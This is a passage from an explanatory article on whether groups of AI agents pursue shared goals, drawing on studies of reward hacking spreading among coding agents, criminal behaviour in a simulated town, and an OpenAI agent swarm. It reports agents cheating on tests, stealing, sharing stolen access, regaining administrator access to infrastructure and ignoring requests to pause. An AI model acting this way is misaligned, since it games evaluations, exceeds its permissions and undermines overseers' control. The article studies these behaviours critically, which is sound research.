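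Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

These results show that a behaviour spread, but not necessarily that a goal did. The agents already had a reason to want their code to pass. Seeing a teammate cheat may have changed what they thought was allowed or possible, without giving them a new aim. No agent had to give up its own success to help another, so the experiments help explain why agents joined in when their peers cheated, but not why some agents made sacrifices.

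The effect also didn't last well outside the conversation where it began. When agents moved to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid never changed the models' weights, so any lasting influence had to come through text the agents could read.

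Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This resistance does not appear to extend to all of Anthropic's models. In *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Two weeks in a simulated town

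These coding agents had clear tasks. *Emergence World*, a study by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI, describes agents in a more open setting. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for up to 15 days, with no goal for the town as a whole. Each had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to survive. The agents could trade, steal, start fires and vote on laws.

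The researchers ran five versions of the town with the same roles and rules. Four used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. These are the results of the runs they reported:

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 of 10 |

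The totals can be misleading because some towns lasted much longer than others. The Grok agents all died within about four days, so their total works out to roughly 46 crimes a day, almost the same rate as in the Gemini town, which lasted the full 15 days. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a summary on the company's website, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which could explain the change by itself.

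Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they did commit crimes in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that they learned bad norms from their neighbours. They may equally have kept the same goal, such as staying alive, and pursued it differently once others were stealing from them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could place Claude agents among scripted neighbours, some of which steal openly but never from the Claude agents. If the Claude agents began to steal too, imitation would be the better explanation.

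The study is too small to support firm conclusions about any of the models. The researchers say they ran each version "several times" and saw the same general pattern, but they don't say how many times, and they report detailed figures from only one run of each. Ten agents in the same town influence one another, so they aren't ten independent trials. The company says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

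### Whose goal is it?

In some ways, the OpenAI agents as a group meet the usual behavioural test for having a goal. They kept working towards a general way to obtain a passing score, tried several routes and moved hundreds of agents to a new one when it looked promising. The work also continued when individual agents stopped. The board's founder handed over its notes, and after the main coordinators of the attack left, another agent became an important coordinator among those that remained.

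On July 19, agents from a different internal model, in a separate evaluation, found material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports that they used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. This shows that one set of agents can build on another's progress, but it doesn't show that the later agents had adopted the earlier agents' aim.

A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that the agents in the attack may have reached the same conclusion separately, without pursuing a common goal. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and most seem to have faced the same kind of obstacle. The near-unanimity in the Claude town, where 98% of votes were in favour, may have a similar cause.

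The volunteers are harder to explain this way, because they put the group's progress ahead of their own tasks. But we can still explain their choices by saying that each one had the goal of helping its peers, without supposing that the group had any goal beyond those of its members.

Attributing a goal to the group would be useful if it helped us predict behaviour that we couldn't predict from the agents' own goals. For example, we might expect some agent to take over any important job left undone, even if the job didn't suit that agent. The evidence is mixed. Agents did fill gaps, but they also duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

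The observer also has to decide whether the group includes everyone who read the board, only those who joined the attack, or just a small team with the same task. Each choice suits a different goal. The group goal is still not a fiction, because the prediction that agents would move to whatever seemed most likely to reveal the scorer could have failed. On present evidence, it is safest to attribute goals to individual agents and to use a group goal as a summary of how they worked together.

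### What a single-agent test would miss

ExploitGym was supposed to be a single-agent test, but the agents interacted. Their interactions showed that they would take orders from strangers, share stolen access and spend their last effort on an experiment for somebody else. Testing them separately could still have revealed their interest in the scorer and their refusal to give up, but not these behaviours. The group also learned some things that a lone agent could not have, because the results arrived only after the agent running the experiment had finished.

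Vaid's results suggest how large this gap can be. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and could have concluded that it usually follows the rule. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the instructions, since many single agents also cheated when told how the system accepted work. The developer would have found that part with more varied single-agent tests, but finding the rest would have required letting the model see what other agents had done and how the system had judged their work.

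Scoring each agent separately can also misrepresent what it was pursuing. An agent that ruined its own task to help the board would count as a failure on ExploitGym. Everitt and colleagues' measure compares a model's performance on its assigned goal with what it could have achieved, so such an agent would seem hardly goal-directed, even if it had worked for days towards the aim it shared with the others.
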